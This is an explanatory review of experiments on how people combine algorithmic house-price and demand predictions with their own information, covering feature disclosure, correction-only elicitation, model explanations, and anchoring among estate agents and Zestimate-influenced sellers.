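Someone who has looked at the house still needs to know whether the model's prediction already accounts for what they saw. People who use prediction tools at work often aren't sure. Holstein and colleagues describe interviews with child-abuse hotline staff, who get a computer's risk score for each call. The staff didn't know exactly which information the model had, and wanted the software to help them see how that information fitted with what they had learned from the caller.

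One remedy is feature disclosure, which means telling people which facts the model uses, and so which it leaves out. This clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another. A second remedy is to ask people only how much the prediction should change to account for what the model leaves out, instead of asking them for a price.

### Three missing facts about houses in Ames

Holstein and colleagues recruited 664 American adults through Prolific, Nextdoor and Facebook groups such as "First Time Home Buyers". They wanted some participants who had spent a lot of time looking at house prices, and 172 said they had. The other 492 count as less experienced. Everyone received $6, and the most accurate tenth received another $6.

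Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used five of them: the year of construction, the number of half bathrooms, the zoning, the overall condition and whether the driveway was paved. The model did not use the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or the rating of materials and finish. Its accuracy was 69.77%, compared with 80.63% for a model with all eight facts. The materials rating and the number of full bathrooms account for nearly all of the difference.

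Participants priced 12 houses with feedback and then another 12 without it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The first group got no prompt about the missing facts.
- The second got one prompt, before the first house, naming the three facts that the model lacked.
- The third got the same prompt at the start and again with every house, where yellow highlighting marked the three facts.

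For example, people in the third group saw a house built in 2004 with two full bathrooms, gas heating and a materials rating of 8 out of 10. The model predicted $197,859. A note beside the prediction listed the three facts missing from the model and suggested taking them into account.

### What people did without a prompt

To see what people relied on, Holstein and colleagues fitted a regression to the estimates for the last 12 houses. Here are the coefficients for people who got no prompt:

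| | Everyone | Less experienced | More experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | 0.381 | 0.374 | 0.400 |
| Full bathrooms | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.230 |
| Materials rating | 0.223 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Heating | −0.067 | −0.081 | −0.027 |

The coefficients are standardised, so 0.381 means that when the model's prediction was one standard deviation higher, people's estimates were 0.381 standard deviations higher, with the three missing facts held constant. The coefficients for the prediction, the bathrooms and the materials rating are statistically significant, but those for heating are not. So people used the two useful facts and mostly ignored the third, even though nobody had told them that the model lacked these facts. One person said they went above the model's price for houses with a materials rating over 6 and below it for the others.

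We can't tell from these figures whether people made big enough corrections, because we would need the matching coefficients for the actual sale prices. The 0.381 figure is also not a weight on advice, because participants gave no initial estimates.

Across all three groups, people's estimates were on average $17,841 closer to the sale price than the model's. This doesn't prove complementary performance, because nobody priced the houses without the model and people might have done just as well alone.

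### What the prompts changed

The group with constant prompts had the largest gain over the model and the group with a single prompt had the smallest:

| Group | Average gain over the model |
| --- | --- |
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| One prompt | $15,560 |
| Constant prompts | $20,226 |

Neither prompted group was significantly more or less accurate overall than the group with no prompt.

Constant prompts did change how people combined the information. Holstein and colleagues used a regression to measure how well the model's prediction and the three missing facts explained people's estimates. With constant prompts, the unexplained variation (the regression's mean squared error) fell by almost half. The entire drop came from the more experienced participants.

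Holstein and colleagues think experienced people normally put more trust in their own reading of all eight facts, including the five the model had already used. Some of the written comments support this. An experienced participant who had seen only the first prompt wrote, "The model predictions did not help my own predictions at all", and gave the missing information as a reason. Another experienced participant, who had constant prompts, started from the prediction, "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on bathrooms and materials, and then moved the price up or down, which is also the right way to correct for a renovated kitchen.

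However, the coefficients for experienced people did not change significantly. Constant prompts may have made them more consistent without changing how much they relied on each fact. Their errors also fell more than those of less experienced people, but the difference could be due to chance because the three groups included only 172 experienced participants in total.

Less experienced people used the materials rating more when they got constant prompts (its coefficient rose from 0.217 to 0.310), but they were hardly more accurate than those with no prompt.

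A single prompt made less experienced people slightly less accurate. It also raised their estimates overall, even though the missing facts pointed to a lower price for half of the houses. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt made people trust the model less without teaching them how to use it better. Constant reminders of which facts were missing may have limited people's doubts about the model to those facts.

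The evidence for this harm is fairly weak. The increase in error was only about twice its standard error, which is borderline for statistical significance. The regression also accounted for differences between houses but not between participants, so it treated one person's 12 estimates almost as if they came from 12 people. This probably made the result look more certain than it was. Still, this experiment provides no evidence that mentioning the missing facts once, in a tutorial, will help.

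### Disclosure in the demand experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues found a clearer benefit from disclosing the algorithm's features. Their second experiment, with 521 people, followed the one in which participants predicted demand from two abstract features and the algorithm used only one. This time, some participants learned which features the algorithm used, and their errors were 25% lower.

The weights that people gave the algorithm help to explain the improvement:

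| | Private information mattered | Private information did not matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without disclosure | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| With disclosure | 0.18 | 0.45 |

People without disclosure already gave the algorithm a little less weight when they knew something important, so their weighting was not strictly constant. They may have noticed from feedback that the algorithm sometimes missed badly. But they reduced its weight by only 0.09, compared with 0.27 for people with disclosure.

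The results below come from applying the weights to two invented houses. Both people handle the private information fairly well, but the first undervalues the public facts.

| | Nothing unusual about the house | Valuable fact missing from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Initial estimate | $360,000 | $470,000 |
| Benchmark estimate | $400,000 | $460,000 |
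| Final estimate with the undisclosed weights | $374,800 | $450,400 |
| Final estimate with the disclosed weights | $378,000 | $457,400 |

Disclosure reduces the average distance from the benchmark from $17,400 to $12,300. About nine tenths of the remaining error is on the first house, where the person has nothing to add and should copy the model. People give the model's prediction a weight of 0.45 there, so they keep more than half of their own misreading. Disclosure can help people see which predictions need correcting, but they may still adjust the others.

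Telling people how much data the algorithm had learned from did not help. This makes sense if people mainly struggle to tell which predictions need correcting. A large training set might be a reason to trust the algorithm more in general, but its size is the same for every product, so knowing it doesn't help people identify those predictions.

### Why the results may differ

The labels probably account for some of the difference between the two experiments. People who know that a second bathroom makes a house more expensive can suspect that a prediction is too low before they see any sale prices. Participants in the demand experiment had to learn how B affected demand and, unless they were told, whether the algorithm had included it.

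The missing facts in Ames were also easy to notice. Across all three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one when describing their method, with 62% mentioning bathrooms, 51% the materials rating, and only 4% heating. If people without prompts were already using the right facts, the prompts had less to add.

Feedback gave participants without prompts another chance to catch up. Holstein and colleagues measured accuracy on the last 12 houses, after everyone had seen the sale prices of the first 12. Prompts may be most useful at the beginning, before people have worked out for themselves what the model is missing, and a test on later houses would not measure that early benefit. One participant without prompts described noticing that the model was sometimes "spot-on" and sometimes far off, and then using it "as sort of a middle ground". That person had learned something from feedback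 but, by this description, was still averaging.

Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more when people have more facts to look through, or don't find out immediately how accurate they were. Hotline staff can have hundreds of facts available about a family. But the number of facts can't explain why these two experiments had different results, because disclosure helped in the one with only two facts.

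Real house prices depend on many things besides the eight facts, which may also have hidden some of the benefit of disclosure. Even someone who used all eight facts perfectly would often have missed by a lot, so better use of the three facts the model lacked would remove only a small part of the total error. An experimenter could test whether the labels matter by giving one group the Ames houses as they are and another group the same numbers under names like "Feature 3". If disclosure helped only the second group, prior knowledge would be the likely reason it did not help the first.

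Prompts can affect more than average accuracy. Holstein and colleagues point out that two ways of combining information can have the same average error but do badly on different cases. A prompt might improve estimates for houses with unusual materials and worsen them for ordinary ones, and the average would not show it.

### Asking only for the correction

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people for a "private information adjustment" instead of the direct forecast they normally give, which is their full estimate. The adjustment is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. In both cases, the algorithm uses the person's answer as an input and produces the final figure.

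For the house that the model predicts is worth $400,000, the person's full estimate is $360,000 and their correction is $30,000. The full estimate is lower than the model's prediction because the person undervalued the public facts by $70,000. This mistake does no harm if the person is perfectly consistent. An algorithm with a record of their past estimates can learn that they always value houses with these recorded facts at $330,000. It can subtract that from $360,000 to get $30,000 for the kitchen, then add the $30,000 to the model's prediction to get $430,000. The full estimate is then as useful as the correction.

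But people are not that consistent. The same person might value the same recorded facts at $310,000 on Monday and $350,000 on Thursday, because they were thinking of different houses or were in a different mood. If they added $30,000 for the kitchen each time, their estimates would be $340,000 and $380,000. An algorithm that subtracts their usual $330,000 would value the kitchen at $10,000 on Monday and $50,000 on Thursday, because it cannot distinguish a better kitchen from a higher valuation of the same floor area.

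A person asked only about the kitchen can answer $30,000 on both days, so their changing view of the public facts doesn't affect the calculation.

People may be inconsistent about the kitchen too, which reduces the advantage of asking for a correction. Suppose private information typically raises or lowers a house's value by $30,000. Suppose also that the person's random errors in reading the public facts are unrelated to their random errors in reading the private ones, and that the algorithm gives the person's answer the best possible weight. Without that answer, the algorithm would typically miss the benchmark by $30,000.

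| Typical random error on public facts | Typical random error on private facts | Typical miss using the full estimate | Typical miss using the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $10,000 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $17,900 | $9,500 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $24,300 | $9,500 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $23,100 | $21,200 |

As the random error on public facts grows, the full estimate becomes a worse guide to the private information, while the correction stays just as good. In the last row, the person is so inconsistent about the private facts that both answers are poor, and asking for the correction gains only $1,900.

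Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same general pattern in their own model. Their experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, support it.

The wording of the question matters, because a person who sees the $400,000 prediction and is asked how much they would change it may compare it with their own $360,000 estimate and answer "take off $40,000". That answer contains the same misreading as their full estimate. To give a useful correction, they have to think only about the kitchen, so they need to know, through feature disclosure or some other way, that the model has no data on kitchens.

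A record of separate corrections would also be easier to check than a record of full estimates. Suppose an agent usually adds $30,000 for a good kitchen, but such houses sell on average for only $15,000 more than the model predicted. The agent's employer could then halve the agent's kitchen corrections without working out how the agent values floor area or location.

Asking a person only about the kitchen does not reveal any error the model makes on the public facts. They may have noticed that similar houses were selling for more than the model predicted, but were not asked about it. An organisation could ask about this separately and request the past sales that support the answer.

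### Replacing the average with a correction

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues designed an intervention to move participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information. Errors fell by 34%.

This is larger than the 25% reduction from disclosure, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them isn't a good measure of how much the new intervention adds to disclosure.

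The improvement fits the reasoning behind the correction question. In the demand task, participants had to learn what both A and B were worth to make an initial estimate, but they needed to learn only about B to correct the algorithm, which had already accounted for A. People who stop averaging their own figure with the algorithm's can also give a final estimate outside the range between the two, which people in the first experiment did too rarely.

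Correcting a house-price model would be harder than correcting the algorithm in the first demand experiment, where the right correction was always 0.75B, or 75 when B is 100. If that algorithm had already included the effect of an average B of 50, the right correction would be +37.5 when B is 100 and −34.5 when B is 4. A participant who still added 0.75B would overshoot by 37.5 on every product. Someone who adds the full $60,000 for a renovated kitchen makes the same mistake, because the model's price already includes the average effect of kitchen renovations.

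### When nobody can list the missing facts

Holstein and colleagues could name the missing facts because they had removed them from the model. A designer normally knows what the model uses but not what its users will find out, such as that a particular house smells of damp or that its owner has to move by Friday.

The designer could list the model's inputs and leave people to work out what is missing, but this would take a long time if the model had hundreds of inputs. The list may also be ambiguous. If it includes "listing photographs", a person who sees a new roof in one of them still can't tell whether the roof affected the model's prediction.

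Some private information is also hard to put into words. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which asking people to explain their criteria sometimes made their judgements worse, because they switched to criteria that were easier to explain but less reliable. An experienced agent may sense that a house will sell well without being able to say why. A form that asks for dollar values for the kitchen, the view and the noise could miss that judgement or lead the agent to invent a reason for it.

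Drawing people's attention to their own impressions can also give biased impressions more influence. Holstein and colleagues give the example of a doctor judging a patient's emotional state, which may be harder when the doctor and patient have different backgrounds. A prompt to consider the patient's mood would then help with some patients and be harmful with others.

### Facts that the model has indirectly

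The model's prediction can mostly account for a fact that is missing from its data. Suppose the model has data on building permits but not on kitchens, and it is pricing a house with a recent permit. Among houses with the same recorded facts, 90% have renovated kitchens, and those sell for $60,000 more than the rest.

The model will have learned that houses with these facts sell for $400,000 on average. The few with old kitchens sell for $346,000 and those with renovated kitchens for $406,000. The right correction is to add only $6,000 for a renovated kitchen or subtract $54,000 for an old one. A person who is correctly told that the model has no data on kitchens, and adds $30,000 for a renovated one, will overestimate the price by $24,000, because most of the houses behind the $400,000 average already have renovated kitchens.

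The type of heating was a fact of this kind in the Ames experiment. On the training houses, less experienced people who had received prompts used heating differently from those who had not. Holstein and colleagues think the prompts encouraged them to try using it. The difference disappeared by the last 12 houses, presumably because they had learned from the feedback that heating was not much help.

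Holstein and colleagues found no sign of double-counting on those last houses, but this is limited reassurance because 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating, so people had little reason to keep paying attention to it. A redundant fact that varied more from house to house might have misled them for longer, especially without feedback.

The researchers could measure how little heating added because the Ames records include it. Such a measurement is impossible for most private information, which the model lacks because nobody recorded it.

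An organisation could still check an important fact on a small scale. It could record the state of the kitchen in a few hundred houses before they are sold, then compare the sale prices with the model's predictions. In the example with the permits, houses with renovated kitchens would sell for about $6,000 more than predicted, on average. It could then tell its staff to start from a correction of $6,000, instead of telling them only that the model has no data on kitchens.

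## Whether explanations help people see what to correct

An explanation can show how much each fact raised or lowered a model's prediction, while feature disclosure only names the facts the model uses. Suppose a model adds $700,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment for its second and third bathrooms. In an early set of experiments, people who could see how the model valued bathrooms corrected this kind of error less than people who could not, even though seeing the value ought to have helped them notice it.

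### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, using records of sales on the Upper West Side of New York. The experiments used two linear regression models, which multiply each fact about an apartment by a fixed number of dollars and add up the results. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight facts, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts, so people with the smaller model had six that it did not use. Those six facts added little accuracy, since the two models predicted prices almost equally well.

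The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features. The model was either "clear", with the dollar value it put on each feature shown to participants, or a "black box", with only its prediction shown. The fifth group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices, then went through 12 more. For each of the 12, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

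The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. The screen showed all the facts participants needed to correct the predictions. They only had to realise that a one-bedroom apartment does not need three bathrooms.

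On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs.

For the real unusual apartment, people with no model had the smallest errors, and people with clear models had larger errors than people with black boxes. The invented unusual apartment had no actual price, but people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated prediction. Results were similar in a second experiment, where 750 new participants saw prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. All participants received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to check the predictions carefully.

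### Why seeing the model's workings made errors harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the dollar values overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. This would also explain why the clear eight-feature model, which put the most numbers on the screen, led to the largest errors on ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

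They also suspected anchoring. People with a clear model could work out its prediction, so they had written down a figure that was too high before giving their own estimate. People with a black box guessed that the model would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before learning there was a model. They then saw each of the model's predictions next to their own estimate, which they could revise. Clear models no longer made people worse at correcting the errors. Pricing the apartments unaided may have made them notice the bathrooms, and seeing their own estimate again may have given them a more sensible anchor.

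A pilot for this experiment revealed a problem with measuring weight on advice. Its participants saw the model's prediction for each apartment before moving on to the next. Those with the clear two-feature model began giving initial estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the dollar values. An explanation can therefore change the initial estimate as well as the final one, and a low weight on advice may mean that someone had already adopted the model's reasoning.

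The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the prediction. It also added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model added $1,050,000 for its bathrooms and only $350,000 for its floor area. Half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people with the black-box model, so anchoring on their own guesses could not fully explain the effect. With the warning, people moved further from the predictions, and the difference between the clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

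This fits information overload, but people who saw "$350,000 per bathroom" may instead have come to believe that a bathroom really is worth that much. A warning would counteract this too, by giving them a reason to doubt the figure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. Overloaded participants would often not know, while those who believed the figure would remember the three bathrooms and defend the price.

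Software can produce such warnings for unusual combinations of recorded facts, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to find those combinations. Software could not warn about a renovated kitchen that nobody recorded. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's might help in that case.

In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) used the same New York data to test another way of directing people's attention. Their 643 participants priced apartments and then reviewed their estimates. Some reviewed pairs that an algorithm had picked because the participant had ranked the two apartments differently from most people. Reviewing these pairs improved accuracy more than reviewing the estimates one at a time. Telling people why the algorithm had picked a pair made no significant difference.

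### What a prediction adds to a person's judgement

The model may also use information the person doesn't have, such as a flood-risk score. The person then has to learn from the prediction as well as correct it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure how much the person can learn from the prediction.

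Imagine an ideal analyst who sees only a person's price estimates but knows exactly how such estimates relate to sale prices. The analyst makes the best predictions possible from them. Now give the analyst the model's predictions as well. The value the model adds is the average improvement in the analyst's score:

added value of V to D = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here D is the person's estimates, V is the new information, and R is the average score of the best possible predictions based on whatever is in the brackets, with smaller errors scoring higher. In practice, researchers train one model to predict prices from D alone and another to predict them from D and V, then compare the two.

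Suppose the analyst's typical error is $50,000 when using only the person's estimates and $40,000 when also using the model's predictions. If the score is the negative squared error, the added value is 2.5 billion minus 1.6 billion, or 900 million squared dollars.

The baseline is the best prediction an analyst could make from the person's estimates, and it may be much more accurate than the estimates themselves. If someone undervalues every house by $70,000, the analyst adds $70,000 to each estimate. A model that corrected only this constant bias would have no added value by this definition, though it would be very useful to the person.

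Swapping D and V gives the value that a person's estimates add to the model's predictions. This can detect private information even when we don't know what it is, but it also counts any public information the person uses better than the model does. Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays and found that radiologists' reports added value to each of five AI models, and vice versa.

They also analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements provided about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements provided only about 30%, so they had left most of the AI's useful information unused.

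### Attributing a prediction to its features

Guo and colleagues wanted an explanation that would show people what a model could add. They started from SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the features behind it. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and year of construction. Its average prediction is $180,000, and for one house it predicts $230,000. If we knew only that house's floor area, we would expect a prediction of $200,000. If we knew only its year, we would expect $190,000. How much each feature adds depends on which one we learn first, so SHAP averages that amount over both orders.

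| Order | Floor area adds | Year adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor area first | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Year first | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Average | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The averages add up to $50,000, the whole difference between this prediction and the average prediction. They describe how the model arrived at its price, but they don't show whether $30,000 is a sensible amount for the floor area or whether the person had already allowed for it.

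The new variant, ILIV-SHAP, uses the same averaging but divides up a different quantity, the value that the prediction adds to human judgement. A feature scores highly if the model gets information from it that people's own estimates lack. To calculate these scores, the researchers first had to collect unaided estimates from a separate group of people. Participants then saw the ordinary SHAP figures in dollars, with the features that scored highly on ILIV-SHAP highlighted.

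### Two equally accurate models

Guo and colleagues tested the highlighting on 421 Americans, who each priced 12 houses in Ames without help and then revised all 12 estimates after seeing a model's predictions. Participants saw six facts about each house, four of them under their normal names. The other two, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values, so people could make little use of them.

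One model used all six facts and the other used only the four with normal names. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that it would be no more accurate than the second. The models' average errors were 14.30% and 14.51% of the sale price. But the six-fact model's predictions could improve people's estimates more. Combining the two in the best possible way would have reduced the average error by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 points for the other model.

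The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell after they saw the predictions.

| | No explanation | Ordinary SHAP | SHAP with highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-feature model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

(These reductions exceed the ideal user's because they start from people's actual errors, which include the steady biases that the ideal user has already removed.)

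With the six-feature model, highlighting increased the gain by about one point, but ordinary SHAP did not increase it. People who saw the highlighting made predictions about as far from the model's as people who saw no explanation, so they were probably not just copying the model.

Average gains with the two models were 6.24 and 5.96 points, which was not a significant difference. Without highlighting, people did slightly better with the four-feature model, which had less to add. The other model had more to offer, as the measure of added value indicated, but people mostly failed to benefit from it until highlighting showed them the useful features.

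Highlighting also seems to have done harm with the four-feature model, where the gain was about a point smaller than with no explanation. It could only mark facts people already understood, and they may have given those facts too much weight. Across both models, the average gain was almost the same with highlighting (6.14 points) as with no explanation (6.15). A designer using this method should therefore first check that the model has enough to add to what people already know.

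The evidence for the one-point improvement is weaker than it looks. The significance tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent. The researchers also excluded 16 people under rules that removed anyone who never revised an estimate. Some of those people may have ignored the model, a response that an explanation might change.

Ordinary SHAP may not have had a fair test either. On two published example screens for the six-feature model, the predictions are $286,100 and $134,900, a difference of $151,200. The SHAP figures on those screens add up to +$56,700 and −$22,300, a difference of only $79,000. SHAP figures should account for the whole difference between the predictions, but these leave almost half of it unexplained. If participants saw figures like these throughout, the explanations understated how much the features affected the predictions.

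In this experiment, the model had information that people lacked, but people knew nothing that the model didn't. The results therefore show whether an explanation helps someone learn from a model, but not whether it would help them add $30,000 for a kitchen the model doesn't know about. Highlighting some of the recorded facts might draw their attention away from the kitchen.

### Explaining with ranges

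A counterfactual explanation describes how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above some threshold. A point counterfactual gives one alternative. For example, the model would predict a price above $400,000 if the house had 1,900 square feet. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 1,850 to 2,100 square feet.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* compares both kinds of explanation with feature importance scores and with no explanation, in an experiment with 236 people. Participants first priced houses while they could see the model's prediction and any explanation. Those who saw ranges had smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, but the other two explanations did not produce a significant improvement. The three explanations also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges are the best.

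Next, participants saw only the facts about a house and estimated both its price and what the model would predict. The groups did about equally well. The ranges may have helped people with the houses in front of them without teaching them how the model worked.

Finally, participants chose whether to let the model price each house or do it themselves. When they could see all ten facts, the range group chose the model more often than the control group, which got no explanation. When they could see only seven, the explanation groups did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they chose the model, and every group chose it more than half the time. People may have deferred to the model simply because they knew it had more facts. As in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the model's price and their own rather than adjusting the model's.

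Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives one reason explanations often don't reduce over-reliance. On easy tasks people can find the answer themselves, and on hard ones the explanation is often as difficult to understand as the task. Explanations of house prices can have the second problem. One Ames screen showed that the lack of a fireplace had lowered a prediction by $13,300. To judge whether that was right, a participant would have needed to know a lot about local prices, which is most of what they needed to price the house. But the New York results show that it isn't enough for an explanation to be easy to check, since anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom.

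### Asking an adviser for reasons

People may not want an explanation at all. Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues studied this in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, using a fictional online rental business. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students learned that similar units had rented for between $110 and $170, and each chose a price. A human or AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower price, based on current market factors. The students could ask for an explanation before setting the final price.

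Students were much less likely to accept advice to lower the price than advice to raise it, even though every recommendation would have raised their expected revenue. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Students resisted a lower price somewhat less when the advice came from the AI.

Only half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than the human adviser. Many who asked kept their original price. Jenkin and colleagues conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice. But the students chose whether to ask, and those who asked may have been the most doubtful to begin with. Explanations could have persuaded some of them even if, as a group, they were no more likely to follow the advice than students who never asked. Giving explanations to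 a random half of the students would have measured the effect better.

People have other reasons for not asking. In a lending experiment described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores for two borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see how it had reached them. The researcher thinks people avoided explanations that might have forced them to confront an unfair decision. This motive is less likely to matter for a rental price, and the students may just have doubted that they would understand the AI's answer.

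### Choosing which explanation to show

If an explanation helps with one model and hurts with another, software could choose what to show for each house. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* tests this idea on the judgements that Guo and colleagues collected in the Ames experiment. Given a person's initial estimate, the software chooses among nine options. It can use that estimate as the final price, use either model's prediction, or have the person revise the estimate. For a revision, it shows one model's prediction with no explanation, ordinary SHAP, or SHAP with highlighting.

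The researchers could not ask the original participants for new revisions, and each person had seen only one of the six combinations of model and explanation. So they trained a neural network on some participants' revisions and used it to simulate how people would respond to the combinations they had not seen. They trained a second network to predict the error from each of the nine options, and the software picked the option with the lowest total of expected error and a penalty for asking.

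When asking for a revision carried no penalty, the average error was 10.53%, compared with 13.35% for always using the four-feature model, the best single option. But the software asked for a revision in only 29 of 1,044 cases (2.8%). It used one model's prediction 473 times, the other's 475 times, and the person's initial estimate 67 times.

Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing among existing figures. When the researchers removed the option of asking and checked the results against people's recorded answers, the error was 10.56%, compared with 10.61% when the software could ask. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about which explanation is best.

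The improvement may not carry over to new houses. The researchers tested the software on new people but on the same 240 houses. It had the facts about each house and had learned from the sale prices, so it may have learned which model was closer for particular houses. The result also depended on how the researchers divided the participants. A second random division gave a similar improvement, but in a third the software's error was 13.88%, slightly worse than the 13.77% from the best single option.

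The software rarely asked for a revision, which is unsurprising because these participants had no private information to contribute. Asking would be more useful with someone who had seen a renovated kitchen, but the software would have trouble identifying such a person. It has only the recorded facts, the two predictions and the person's initial estimate, so it could not tell without asking whether a high estimate came from the kitchen or from a misjudged floor area.

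## Valuers, price managers and forecasters at work

Estate agents and valuers usually visit a house before they price it, so they often know things the model does not, such as whether the kitchen has been renovated. They also know the local market, and they can lose a client or, in a valuer's case, be sued if they get the price wrong. They might therefore be better than participants in an online experiment at deciding how far to follow a model's prediction.

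### Estate agents and the listing price

Northcraft and Neale tested this in 1987, using listing prices instead of a model's predictions. As Plous describes in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, dozens of estate agents each spent 20 minutes at one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. They got a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including recent sales nearby, but not the official appraisal. The packets for each house were identical except for its listing price, which was 4% or 11–12% above or below the appraised value.

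Here are the agents' average answers for the house with an official appraisal of $135,000:

| Listing price in the packet | Agents' valuation | Lowest offer they would accept as the seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

The highest and lowest listing prices differed by $30,000, and the corresponding valuations differed by $14,550, or 49% as much. Most of the difference in valuations is between the first two rows. Above $129,900, the listing price hardly mattered, but each average comes from a small number of agents, so the uneven pattern could be chance.

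The agents may have been right to use the listing price, since a real seller knows the house and they couldn't have known that researchers had made up the figure. But only one in ten mentioned it among their top three considerations. If the rest didn't realise they were using it, they can't have decided how much weight to give it.

Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a stronger effect in a later experiment. Their anchoring index, which compares the gap between people's estimates with the gap between the list prices they saw, was 67% for estate agents and 86% for students, so expertise helped only a little. The researchers suggest that the students used the list price deliberately because they did not know what the house was worth, while the agents followed it without noticing.

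Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that people familiar with property often neglected pricing information that was hard to work through and based their expectations on the asking price. Hansz (2004), in *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment*, gave American appraisers identical valuation problems but told only some of them about a pending mortgage, and the two groups' valuations differed significantly. A pending mortgage is very weak evidence of a house's value, but appraisers can use it to guess which valuation would suit the client. Hansz thinks experienced appraisers may have become unconsciously sensitive to what clients want.

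### Sellers and the Zestimate

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, studied how much Zillow's Zestimate affects real sellers. They recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample was the 39,407 homes that went on sale. They found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.66%.

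A simple comparison of Zestimates with listing prices couldn't establish this, because a good house has a high Zestimate and a high listing price even if the seller never looks at Zillow. Fu and colleagues needed something that changed the Zestimate without changing what the seller knew. They found it in the comparable homes that Zillow uses:

1. Some of these homes are in other neighbourhoods, and Zillow shows them on the seller's page only briefly or not at all.
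2. Sellers and their agents mostly look at homes nearby, so they are unlikely to have taken these distant ones into account.
3. When the distant homes' own Zestimates are higher, the Zestimate of the house for sale tends to be higher too.
4. If the listing price is also higher, the seller was probably responding to the Zestimate.

They based the measurement on distant homes that had appeared on the seller's page no more than twice in six visits. They also accounted for the size and age of the house, recent sale prices nearby, and monthly conditions in each neighbourhood.

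This works much like randomly assigning advice in an experiment. Suppose a seller has a renovated kitchen and would list at $430,000 when the Zestimate is $400,000. If distant homes raise the Zestimate by 1%, to $404,000, the listing price rises by 0.66%, to about $432,800. If sellers take a weighted average of the Zestimate and their own estimate, in percentage terms, then 0.66 is the average weight they give the Zestimate. The researchers could measure this without seeing any seller's initial estimate.

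The method assumes that the distant homes affect the listing price only through the Zestimate. This might fail if large old houses came into fashion across the city. The distant homes and the house for sale would all become more valuable, and a good agent would know about the trend without looking at Zillow. Some of the 0.66% would then come from the agent's own knowledge.

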